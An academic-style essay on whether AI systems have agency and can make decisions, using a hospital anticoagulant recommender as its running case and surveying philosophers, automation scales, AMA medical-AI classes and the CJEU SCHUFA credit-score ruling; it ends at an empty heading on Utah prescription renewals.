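- **Principled agency** is the pursuit of goals within rules, as when a footballer tries to score without handling the ball.
- **Supervised and deferential agency** is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over, as a referee can stop play.
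- **Responsible agency** includes the ability to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend it or change it in response.

An agent may have any of these forms in a single domain, such as traffic. Nyholm's argument about the car then runs as follows:

1. The car pursues travel goals in response to what its sensors detect, and it follows traffic rules. It therefore has basic and principled agency.
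2. Someone can take over from the car, stop it or update it, so its agency is supervised. It cannot discuss the reasons for what it does, so its agency is not responsible.
3. A supervised agent that acts on someone else's initiative, and in the service of that person's goals, is collaborating with that person.
4. People set the car's goals. The traveller chooses the destination, while designers and lawmakers set the standards of safety.
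5. The car is therefore taking part in a collaboration that people initiate, supervise and manage.

Nyholm supports the third premise by comparing the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting individually. If the parent tells her to rake leaves and checks that she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even if she does most of the work. Nyholm thinks the car is always like the child raking leaves. It is in effect a junior partner and, unlike the child, has no projects of its own.

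The argument applies fairly easily to the ward. The hospital wants fewer clots without too many bleeds, the developer adds rules about when the system must not recommend the drug, and the physician can overrule it. Nyholm also considers a privately owned car that its manufacturer keeps updating. The car collaborates with both its owner, who chooses the goal, and the company, which determines how the car pursues it. By the same reasoning, the system on the ward has two senior partners, the physician and the developer, who may never have spoken to each other.

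### Köhler's reply

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, grants that current AI systems have supervised agency but disputes the third premise, that supervised agency in the service of someone else's goals amounts to collaboration. He says agents need a shared intention to act together, and he considers whether a machine could have one under the leading accounts. On Gilbert's account, the parties must be able to have obligations to each other, which Köhler thinks only morally responsible agents can have. Searle treats the intention that "we" do something as a basic biological phenomenon, which excludes machines. Bratman's account is the most favourable to Nyholm, so Köhler examines whether the car meets its conditions.

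Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to go to her home address. The car may intend to drive there, and she may intend to use the car to get there. Neither has to intend that they drive there together for the car to do everything she wants from it. Supervised agency therefore doesn't require the person and the machine to act together.

Bratman restricts his theory to small groups without "asymmetric authority relations", so one could object that it doesn't apply to unequal partners. Köhler answers with Scott Shapiro's extension of the theory, in which a subordinate adopts the authority's orders as subplans and adjusts other plans to fit them. The extension changes how the plans come to mesh, but the parties must still intend the joint activity, and the car still does not meet this condition.

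Köhler argues instead that people use these systems as instruments. Something can be both an agent and an instrument, as when people ride horses or train dogs to find drugs. A police dog has goals, perceives its surroundings and obeys a handler who can call it off, but the handler is still using it. Köhler even argues that in Nyholm's example of an adult directing a child through a bank robbery, the adult is using the child.

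Köhler is right about the third premise, because his counterexample shows that supervision is not enough for collaboration. The child with the rake makes the premise attractive, but she probably understands that she and her parent are clearing the garden together, whereas the car doesn't need to represent anything like that. The counterexample does not rule out that a machine could collaborate, and Köhler leaves open that a suitably designed one might meet Bratman's conditions. He expected that most systems would have no need to, which was a safer prediction in 2020 than it is now that some AI agents plan tasks with their users. Nyholm's claim that these machines do not act independently of people still holds, because instruments don't act independently either.

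The instrument view has its own difficulty, which is identifying whose instrument the system is. A police dog serves its handler's purposes. The system on the ward serves the physician's purposes, but it also applies the developer's judgement about how many bleeds are worth risking to prevent one clot. A physician who doesn't know about that judgement carries out part of the developer's policy while believing she is using a tool. Köhler discusses both designers and users, so he can recognise both roles, but calling the system an instrument does not settle whose purposes prevail when they differ.

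### Agency in the network

Nyholm and Köhler both start with separate agents and ask how they are related. Relational accounts start with the relations instead. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) use the term "co-agency" for agency that emerges from the interaction of people, devices and institutions and that none of them has alone. Kropp, a sociologist, and Renner, a child psychiatrist, develop the idea through the case of a boy called Noah, a composite based on two research projects.

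Noah is in kindergarten when the COVID-19 pandemic begins, and he learns to wash his hands conscientiously. Two years later the washing has become a compulsion, and he eventually demands that his father use a different sink. Three more years pass before he gets therapy. His family is then offered a place in a trial of a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability. When his stress rises, the wristband gives him a gentle impulse as a cue to use mental strategies against the urge to wash. The therapists hope it will extend their help beyond a weekly 45-minute session. His father worries that Noah will come to depend on it.

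Noah's washing is close to automatic, and the device is meant to help him make conscious choices again. This reverses the usual picture, in which people deliberate and machines run automatically. The device may also change the aims of the people around him. His family could learn from the alerts which situations are stressful and start avoiding them, which the therapists would regard as a setback. Kropp and Renner conclude that the treatment's goals partly emerge from the interaction, so nobody can say in advance who will contribute what.

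This is good evidence that a device can influence what people want, but it doesn't require us to attribute agency to the network instead of the people. A bathroom scale can also change its owner's goals, and it is still an instrument.

A 2024 proposal, "agency as impact", is relational in a different way. Under this proposal, both individual things and networks can have agency, but it depends on what they do in a particular setting, not on their inner capacities. Something is an agent if it makes a difference to the activities of the people who ascribe agency to it. An ultrasound machine is an agent when a doctor relies on its images for a diagnosis, but not when another doctor disregards the same images. Dice are agents if someone uses them to decide what to wear.

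Agency as impact also comes in degrees. Something can have an impact by setting goals, sensing, evaluating, acting, designing or regulating, and some of these have more impact than others. A doctor who simply follows a system's diagnoses has less agency than the system, even though she formally makes the decision. Because this proposal treats influence over a decision as enough for agency, the faulty program that showed the physician a random number would be an agent whenever the number influenced her decision.

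That result points to a common objection, that relational views make it hard to tell a participant in a decision from a condition for it. The ward's electricity supply and the light the physician reads by make a difference to every decision there. The network around Noah's wristband includes cost pressures and data protection rules. A shortage of therapy places helps to explain why anyone would offer him the device, but the shortage did not take part in choosing it.

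Defenders of relational views can reply that contributions to a network differ in kind. Kropp and Renner use the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between intermediaries, which pass something on unchanged, and mediators, which transform it. A cable that carries Noah's pulse reading is an intermediary, while an algorithm that selects and weighs readings and turns them into an alert is a mediator. Supporters of agency as impact can add that whether a machine counts as a participant or a condition should depend on how people use it, because a machine whose output everyone ignores takes no part in the decision.

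The reply deals with the cable but not with the shortage of therapists, which transforms the treatment as much as any algorithm does. To distinguish the human contribution, Kropp and Renner add that people can deliberately change technology, which cannot change itself, and that only people authorise its introduction. But the ability to change something deliberately belongs to individual members, so the reply brings back part of what relational views were supposed to replace. These views are more useful for tracing influence through a hospital than for identifying who decided.

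### What the views imply for the ward

The accounts give different descriptions of the three versions of the ward case:

| Account | Conventional | Integrative | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared intention or joint commitment | Physician and patient can decide together, without the program as a party | The same, unless the system can take part in their planning or commitments | Nobody decides together about this patient |
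| Collaboration led by people | Doubtful, because the program hardly pursues a goal | The system is the physician's junior partner | A collaboration only if someone supervises the system |
| Instrument | The physician uses it | The physician uses it, within limits the hospital sets | The hospital uses it |
| Co-agency | Agency emerges among physician, patient and program | The network also shapes the evidence and the record | The network still includes those who authorise and maintain the system |
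| Agency as impact | The program is an agent if its output sways the physician | The system has an impact by sensing and evaluating | The system also acts, and the physician has no direct impact |

The fully automated version is the hardest case for Nyholm. An engineer who reviews the results and updates the software every month provides some supervision, but too late for a patient who received the wrong drug last night. Nyholm restricts his argument to machines that people can control, at least indirectly, so a hospital that wanted to call its night-time system a collaborator would have to show that someone could stop it. On Köhler's account, the hospital is using an instrument even if nobody is watching, though perhaps recklessly.

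In the integrative version, the answer can depend on the physician's habits. If she came to accept every recommendation, the system would remain her instrument on Köhler's view and her junior partner on Nyholm's, because she could still overrule it. On the view of agency as impact, she would have lost agency to it. On Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts, if she accepted every recommendation whatever the patient told her, she and the patient would also no longer be deciding together, and the system would not have replaced her as his partner.

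## Whether a machine can decide

The system on the ward might be able to decide alone, even though it does not decide together with the physician. That depends on what deciding requires, not on what the hospital allows the system to do. Philosophers and computer scientists already disagreed about this in the 1970s, when the most impressive programs played checkers and advised on antibiotics.

### Moor and Weizenbaum

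In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguished two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, deciding is selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror. In the broad sense, it includes the process that leads to the selection, such as finding and comparing the options. Anyone can use a computer to decide in the narrow sense, much as they might use a coin. Moor claimed that computers can also decide in the broad sense.

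Moor's main example was a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. No computer could search every possible line of play, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that weighted features of the board. It played many games, sometimes against itself, and adjusted the weights as it learned which features mattered. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a human champion. The program found the available moves, evaluated them and selected one, which Moor considered a paradigm of decision-making.

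One objection is that deciding has to be conscious. Moor replied that people often make complex decisions while driving in heavy traffic and thinking about something else. The example shows that a particular decision need not be conscious, but it doesn't show that something which is never conscious can decide, because the driver could have paid attention to the road at any moment.

Another objection is that people make the decisions and only use computers to do so. Moor answered that this confuses the ability to decide with the power, or authority, to decide. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them. Americans use their president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision-maker.

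The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had drawn a different distinction, between deciding and choosing, in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he thought of deciding as a computation, which someone can program, and of choosing as the product of judgement, which includes emotions and other things that calculation leaves out. *Judging Computation* quotes him as writing that "judgment" is "not the proper word" for how computers reach their decisions.

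In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum allowed that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and even get some right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought computers would always be outsiders to human concerns. Moor replied that an outsider may lack information and still be competent. For example, a computer never has a bacterial infection, but it may be very good at deciding how to treat one.

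Moor thought that only evidence could show how competent a computer is at a given kind of decision, and that the right evidence depends on the standards for success. If someone bets on horses, the record of wins is enough. If a professor grades essays, there is no clear record of correct grades, so we look at the reasons for each grade. Moor's medical example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could show which rules had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

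The anticoagulant decision involves both kinds of standard. A hospital can count how many patients have clots or bleeds after following the system's advice, but it can't determine from those counts how many bleeds are worth risking to prevent one clot. The physician needs reasons for that part of the decision.

### Degrees of agency

Moor's broad sense applies to very different machines. More recent authors have tried to describe the differences by giving each system an agency profile. In 2024, Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposed a profile with five dimensions:

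- **Goal-directedness.** A system has a minimal level if it seeks out or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation, so that attributing a goal to it helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but pocket calculators do not. At a high level, a system represents the value of different outcomes and, separately, which actions lead to them, and it uses both to calculate which action is best. A system that has only learned which actions tend to pay off is acting out of habit.
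- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system can start to behave without anyone activating it. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and it can develop behaviour and goals that the designer did not intend.
- **Efficacy.** A system has none if its output has no effect until a person acts on it. It has a low level if it controls its environment under human supervision, or if that environment is only virtual. It has a high level if it acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring.
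- **Planning.** The minimum is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means selecting a step because of what it will make possible later. The further ahead a system can plan, the higher its level.
- **Intentionality.** This is the ability to act for reasons, which is central to the standard conception of agency. In Dung's view, a system has it if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are other ways to have it.

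Goal-directedness is the most basic of the five dimensions. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and knock things over, but its movements would serve no purpose. Dung therefore holds that a system without at least minimal goal-directedness cannot have any of the other four to any degree and is not an agent. None of the dimensions requires consciousness by definition, but he leaves open whether a being could reach the highest level of all five without it.

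Some of these dimensions matter much more to deciding than others. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy, but such a patient can still decide whether to have an operation. A decision does not require self-starting behaviour either, since a physician who considers a drug only when a nurse mentions it still decides whether to prescribe it. Goal-directedness is the dimension closest to deciding, because its upper level involves comparing options.

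*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026) treats decision-making as one of seven separate capacities. The first is representation, the capacity to detect and represent one's surroundings, one's own state and the available actions. Goal-directedness is the capacity to have goals or values and use resources to pursue them. Expectation combines these two by giving each available action an expected value. Decision-making is the capacity to select and initiate an action based on those expected values or some other criterion. The remaining capacities are planning and self-monitoring; learning from the difference between what the system expected and what happened; and autonomy, which is exercising the other six without outside control.

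The ward case shows how the first four fit together. Suppose that without the anticoagulant, the patient has a 4 per cent chance of a clot and a 1 per cent chance of a serious bleed. With it, he has a 1 per cent chance of a clot and a 3 per cent chance of a bleed. The system's developer has counted a clot as 10 units of harm and a bleed as 8. The expected harm of each option is then:

- withhold: 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.48
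- start: 0.01 × 10 + 0.03 × 8 = 0.34

The system selects "start" because 0.34 is the smaller number. If the developer had counted a bleed as 20 units, the results would be 0.60 for withholding and 0.70 for starting, and the system would select "withhold" for the same patient.

Chai and Railton's definition of the capacity for decision-making includes initiating the action, so a system that only recommends does not quite have it. The ability to decide is better understood as the ability to make the selection. The hospital could connect the same program to the drug orders, as in the fully automated version, without changing how it compares the options. This would add efficacy and authority, but the program could already make the selection.

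### Three clinical systems compared

Dung observed that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, and that language models cannot act on the world because they only produce text. These remarks describe earlier chatbots, and even then he made an exception for models that developers had augmented. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) discusses one such model, Coscientist, which has access to web search and laboratory equipment. Given a chemistry task, it looked up suitable conditions for a reaction and then ran the reaction in a real laboratory.

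Such systems are no longer unusual. Chai and Railton write that today's AI agents act to change the world, evaluate plans and form sub-goals. Under Utah's programme, a chatbot can renew a prescription before a physician sees the request. People still give most agents their tasks, but one instruction can now start a long series of actions.

The table applies Dung's dimensions to three hypothetical systems that might help manage anticoagulants. The alert sounds when a patient's risk score passes a fixed number. The recommender is the conventional version of the ward system, which estimates both risks with a model trained on data from past patients and returns the option with less expected harm. The agent is a language model of the kind available in 2026, with access to the ward's records and ordering system. A physician has told it to keep the patient's treatment safe until discharge, and it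 orders tests under staff supervision.

| Dimension | Fixed-threshold alert | Treatment recommender | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None: the rule already predicts everything it does | Minimal: the goal of reducing harm helps to predict its output for very different patients | Moderate: if a result is missing, it finds another way to the same end |
| Autonomy | None: it applies a rule that people wrote | None: it learned from data, but it runs only when someone enters a case | Moderate: it starts new steps as results arrive, though a physician set the task |
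| Efficacy | None: someone has to respond to the alert | None: the physician has to act on the output | Low: its orders take effect, but staff supervise it and draw the blood |
| Planning | None: each alert stands alone | None: it compares two options once | Moderate: it orders a kidney test because the right dose will depend on the result |
| Intentionality | None: it has no beliefs | None: it cannot examine its reasons | Uncertain: it can state and revise reasons, but these may not be what produces its orders |

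The recommender's score for goal-directedness is debatable. The recommender does not maintain any state of the world, so a strict reader might class it with the pocket calculator. It would then not be an agent on Dung's account, but it would still compare two options and select one. A system can therefore decide in Moor's broad sense with very little agency, or perhaps none.

Dung also holds that one system has more agency than another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the language-model agent outranks the recommender, and the recommender outranks the alert. The rule leaves many other pairs unranked. An insulin pump that measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the dose acts on his body more directly than the language-model agent does, but it plans much less. To rank the two, someone would have to decide how much planning makes up for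 a lack of efficacy, and the concept of agency does not determine that amount.

Profiles also depend on which dimensions their authors choose. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses eight, including embodiment and how well a system's parts work together. A video recommender scores high for goal-directedness because its training tailors everything it does to increasing viewing time, but it scores very low for embodiment and for reflecting on its goals. Crook warns that people recognise agents largely by their bodies and self-initiated movements, so they may not notice when a program with neither is pursuing a goal against their interests.

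### Arguments against machine decisions

Popa's main claim in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is that the goals an AI system pursues belong to people. In one of her examples, a program that monitors a user's mental health may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous, and advise the user accordingly. The program's workings alone do not explain this. It makes sense if the aim is to get people to seek help, and the designers set that aim. Any goals the program sets for itself are only steps towards the designers' goals. Animals, by contrast, have goals such as survival that no designer gave them.

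Popa thinks some AI systems have minimal agency even though people supplied their goals. This view is more generous than that of Barandiaran and colleagues, whose conditions for agency she borrows. But she denies that the systems are moral agents.

Her argument is compatible with a machine being able to decide. A newly qualified nurse takes on the hospital's goal of preventing clots but can still decide how to pursue it for a particular patient. The argument also draws attention to the developer's part in the decision. With the risks given earlier, the recommender selects "start" whenever a bleed counts as less than one and a half times as bad as a clot, and it cannot revise the values assigned to them.

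In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier makes a different argument. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, van Lier proposes that agents are entities that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, for example, but it can settle when to eat and which way to go to its food. Its options depend on what kind of animal it is, its personal history and its environment. Someone who knows these can form reasonable expectations about what it will do, but cannot predict it exactly. Some definitions count anything that changes its surroundings as an agent, which van Lier considers too broad because it would include earthquakes.

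Van Lier left open whether language models meet this standard, and asked, for example, whether they can choose not to respond. In the later paper, van Lier and the physicist Muñoz-Gil describe an agent as something whose history, abilities and environment influence its actions, whose actions change all three in turn, and which develops new goals along the way. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the models should learn and how. They made an exception for characters that a language model controlled in a simulated town. These characters remembered what had happened to them and used those memories to make plans, so they fitted the description within the simulation.

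The ward's recommender fails this test because copies of it in two hospitals would return the same answer to the same data, whatever had happened to each copy before. An agent that remembers earlier cases and forms new sub-goals comes closer to passing. However, it isn't obvious that deciding requires a personal history that keeps growing. A physician who forgot every case overnight could still weigh the risks for a new patient in the morning.

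In 2020, Alexis Fritz and colleagues took the stricter position that the words "agent" and "agency" should apply only to human beings. They accepted that what computers do can matter morally, but thought that using the same words for people and computers blurs the differences between them and makes it harder to do justice to human responsibility. Moor had the opposite worry, that if we refuse to say that computers decide, we will underestimate how much control we have given them. Both worries are reasonable, but they are about the effects of the words we use. A hospital that reserved "agency" for its staff would still need to find out what its software can do.

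Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026) that accounts of agency based on a system's internal representations should include coherence, or unity of purpose, as a further dimension. Agents usually have several goals and have to trade them off in a fairly stable way. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep his friends' respect. If he favours one goal at one moment and the other at the next, he may achieve neither. As systems become more capable, their more complex ways of choosing actions create more opportunities to undermine themselves, so they need better mechanisms for coherence.

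Shea does not deny that AI systems can be agents, and people are often incoherent too. But adding coherence as a dimension changes the comparison of the three clinical systems. The recommender always applies the same two values for harm, so it weighs clots against bleeds the same way for every patient. The language-model agent might treat bleeding as the greater danger in the morning and clotting in the afternoon, because a nurse had worded her notes differently. If so, the recommender would be more coherent, and the agent would no longer outrank it. A hospital could test for this by giving the agent the same case in several wordings.

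### List's case for choice in machines

The strongest case for machine choice comes from List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He uses "free will" in a modest sense, for the capacity to choose and to control the resulting action, and sets three conditions for it:

1. **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
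3. **Causal control:** its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

To find out whether a system meets them, List suggests asking whether we can best explain its behaviour by assuming that it does. He uses the same kind of reasoning for organisations.

Critics doubt that language models have beliefs, because they can give inconsistent answers to different prompts and may only reproduce statistical patterns in text. List replies that something that works like a belief may help a model predict text well. He cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of where places are and when events happened, and that these held up when the prompt was reworded.

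List argues that a machine running on a deterministic program, in which each state fixes the next, can still meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Only one thing can happen next given the exact state of every circuit, but several things may be possible given only the system's goals and information, and choices belong to this second level. The same would be true of people if their brains turned out to be deterministic. A choice can also be predictable. List's friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. If that is right, van Lier's agents do not have to be unpredictable.

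Suppose the language-model agent orders a kidney test to check that a dose is safe. It meets the third condition, causal control, if it would not have ordered the test without that aim and would still have ordered it in similar circumstances with that aim. The aim then explains the order better than any description of the underlying computation does. Staff could investigate this by changing the agent's instructions and seeing whether its orders change to match.

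List thinks a system can be an agent without acting all the time. One that waits for a prompt may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a while. But he excludes simple machines such as thermostats, because we can explain mechanically why a thermostat turns on the heating just as well as by saying it chose to. He says the same about a chess computer, since we can treat it as a rule that assigns a next move to each position. Moor, by contrast, regarded the checkers program as a very clear case of a computer making a decision.

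By List's test, the alert is not a choosing agent. The recommender probably isn't either, because "it returns the option with less expected harm" explains its output without mentioning choice. The language-model agent is a better candidate, because nobody could explain its orders by going through the billions of numbers in the model, while an explanation in terms of its aims is short and useful.

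This seems to make choice depend on how well we understand a machine. If engineers discovered a simple rule behind all the agent's orders, it would apparently stop being a choosing agent, though nothing in it had changed. List can reply that a good explanation is only evidence of the capacity to choose, so the engineers would have shown that the agent never had it. The reply works, but it makes our present ignorance of how these models work a poor reason to credit them with choice. The tests of coherence and causal control are better evidence.

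Whether a machine can decide therefore depends on which standard we use. If deciding is settling a practical question by selecting one of several options, a system that can compare the options and select one can decide, and ordinary treatment recommenders already can. If only a choosing agent can decide, recommenders do not qualify, but today's language-model agents may if their aims are stable enough to explain what they do. Mele's standard, that deciding is forming an intention, is the hardest to apply to language-model agents because their intentionality is the most uncertain part of their profile.

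### What the ability does not establish

A machine that can decide is not necessarily responsible for its decisions. According to List, moral responsibility requires both the capacity for choice and moral cognition. Other animals may be able to choose, but they arguably lack moral cognition. Moor held that computers are causally responsible for their decisions, but not legally or morally responsible.

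The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that people understand the wrongness of torture partly because they have felt pain, so a computer that has never felt anything could have only a superficial knowledge of it. The argument does not imply that computers would make worse decisions than people, and it would not apply to a computer that was conscious and had feelings.

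Competence is neither enough to justify giving a machine a decision nor always necessary. Moor imagined a computer that tells people every morning whether to put on the left shoe or the right one first. It could do this competently, but it would be a pointless intrusion. He also thought it could be right to use a less competent computer for work that is very dangerous or boring for people.

Moor did set one firm limit, which was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that we cannot keep values out of computer decisions this way, because the two are intertwined. The recommender on the ward supports her point. Every time it selects "start", it applies someone else's judgment of how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, even when the patient fears a bleed far more.

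## How much of a decision is handed to the machine

A hospital can give the same recommender very little authority or a great deal. It could show the recommendation to the physician and wait for her order, start the drug unless she objects within ten minutes, or start it and tell her afterwards. The recommender would compare the two options equally well in each case. Engineers have classified arrangements like these since the 1970s, and medical organisations, AI researchers and courts now have to classify them too.

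### Levels and stages of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. In outline, its ten levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
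6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and then has to inform the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The most important step for authority is from level 5 to level 6. If the physician has gone to help another patient, a level 5 system does nothing, but a level 6 system starts the anticoagulant. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say in *Humanwashing* that one of the main questions to ask about any design is whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. They think people who say a system has a "human in the loop" usually leave this unclear, often to make the system look safer than it is.

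A single scale works badly for a program that shows the physician the patient's two risks and recommends nothing, because the program does most of the difficult analysis but makes no choice. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this by dividing the work into the four stages of acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Each stage has its own level of automation, so the program that only shows risks is highly automated in analysis and not at all in selection. They proposed choosing each level by looking first at how the automation would affect the performance of the people working with it, and then at its reliability and the consequences of its errors.

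The four stages begin once there is a question to answer. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) adds a trigger that starts the process, and optional controls on the decision and its execution. If the ward's software selects which patients to consider for an anticoagulant, the hospital has handed over the trigger, even if a physician makes every decision that follows. Companies can hand over the controls too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers have delegated most of the review of their agents' work to other AI systems, while people still make the major decisions.

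Marx and colleagues also suggest that a system can have most of the authority if the task is routine, the goal is clear, the options are few and mistakes are forgivable, as when a factory checks car parts for paint faults. The anticoagulant decision is routine and has only two options. But a bleed may be irreversible, and the goal is unclear until someone has weighed bleeds against clots, so their framework favours keeping a person involved.

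### Medical classes and user roles

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes CPT, the set of codes that US physicians use to report their services to insurers. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* divides medical AI into three classes. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or a classification from them. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, but leaves the conclusion to the physician. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement. By June 2026, 43 CPT codes were classified this way, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

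The autonomous class has three levels, which the AMA's panel revised in May 2026. The earlier wording is in the AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025).

| Level | Earlier version | Version of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Offers options that a physician can contest and has to act on | Recommends a definitive diagnosis or specific treatment, which a physician uses her judgement to accept or reject |
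| II | Initiates diagnosis or treatment, with an alert or a chance to override it | Has to leave a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it takes effect |
| III | Initiates treatment, which continues unless a physician takes the initiative to contest it | Initiates treatment, which continues unless a physician intervenes, but physicians must oversee and review its performance |

The revision narrows the autonomous class by requiring a conclusion to be a definitive diagnosis or a specific recommendation, where the earlier wording also allowed the likelihood of a disease. It also strengthens the physician's position at the upper levels. The earlier Level II did not rule out giving the physician a chance to override an order only after the patient had taken the medication, when an override would do little good.

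*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies systems by what is left for the user to do:

- **Operator.** The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **Collaborator.** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge.
- **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential.
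- **Observer.** The user can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off, but has no other control.

Before writing a report, for example, an agent asks a user acting as a consultant what the report should be like, but asks a user acting as an approver only to confirm the format it has chosen. Feng and his co-authors warn that approvers may start to give permission without thinking. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent operates, and that developers renew the certificate when they give the agent new tools or put it in a new setting.

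The proposed way of measuring the level of autonomy is less convincing. An evaluator would first run the agent alone, then add more and more help from a user until it completed enough of its tasks. That measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to its ability than to its authority. If a hospital requires a very reliable agent to get a signature for every order, the agent has little authority, but it could still score as fully autonomous on this test.

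### Where the scales disagree

The closest match for each version of the ward case is as follows:

| Scale | Conventional | Integrative | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | 4: it suggests one option | 4: it suggests one option | 7 if it notifies the physician, 8 if she has to look in the record |
| Four stages | High in analysis, moderate in selection | High in acquisition too | High in all four, though a nurse gives the drug |
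| Appendix S | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level III, if physicians review its performance |
| User roles | Operator | Approver | Observer, if there is an off switch |

The conventional and integrative versions are classified the same way on the ten levels and in Appendix S, because both systems recommend one option and then wait. But they differ greatly when classified by user role. The physician operates the conventional program, whereas the integrative one gathers the evidence and writes in the record without asking her, and needs her only for the order. The hospital has therefore handed over more of the decision in the integrative version only if choosing the evidence is part of deciding. The four stages give the most useful description here, because they show which parts of the process have changed.

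Under Appendix S, the conventional program, which Braun and colleagues compared to a stethoscope, is "autonomous" because it derives a specific recommendation without a physician's help. If it showed only the two risks, it would be augmentative. The AMA explains that "automated" refers to the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. The class therefore describes how the software produces its answer, and only the levels within the class describe what happens next. A hospital that reported using "autonomous AI" might have given it no authority.

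All of these scales describe one person and one machine, and on the ward that person is the physician. At both level 4 and level 8, the patient can refuse the drug only if someone tells him what it is, and none of the scales records whether anyone does.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday says that employers make the decisions.

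The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether SCHUFA had made such a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), and reasoned as follows:

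1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The concept is therefore broad enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA produced this probability by automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
3. The lender drew "strongly" on the score. The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases, so the score itself affected the applicant significantly.
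4. Where a score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is therefore a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU supported this reading by considering what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so it would not owe applicants the information that the GDPR requires about such decisions. The bank could not supply that information because it generally would not have it. Applicants could then be left without the explanation they have a right to.

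Under the ruling, such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

A score can therefore count as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs every refusal. Wilson and colleagues point out that rules covering only fully automated decisions encourage companies to say that a human is involved. After the ruling, however, a scoring company cannot escape Article 22 by pointing to someone at the bank unless that person has a real part in the decision.

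It is less certain how large a part the score must play in the lender's choice to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. The same score might not be a decision if SCHUFA sent it to a bank that gave it little weight, so whether SCHUFA decides depends partly on how its customers use the scores. The CJEU accepted "almost all cases" as enough but did not say whether seven in ten would be.

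A physician can agree with the system at a high rate without drawing strongly on it. Suppose she follows its recommendation for 95 patients in every 100. She may examine each patient and usually reach the same conclusion independently. But if she looks only at the recommendation, she is drawing strongly on the system, and a European hospital could have difficulty arguing that her signature kept its treatment decisions outside Article 22. To tell which is happening, the hospital would need to know what she would have done without the system.

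### Prescription renewals in Utah

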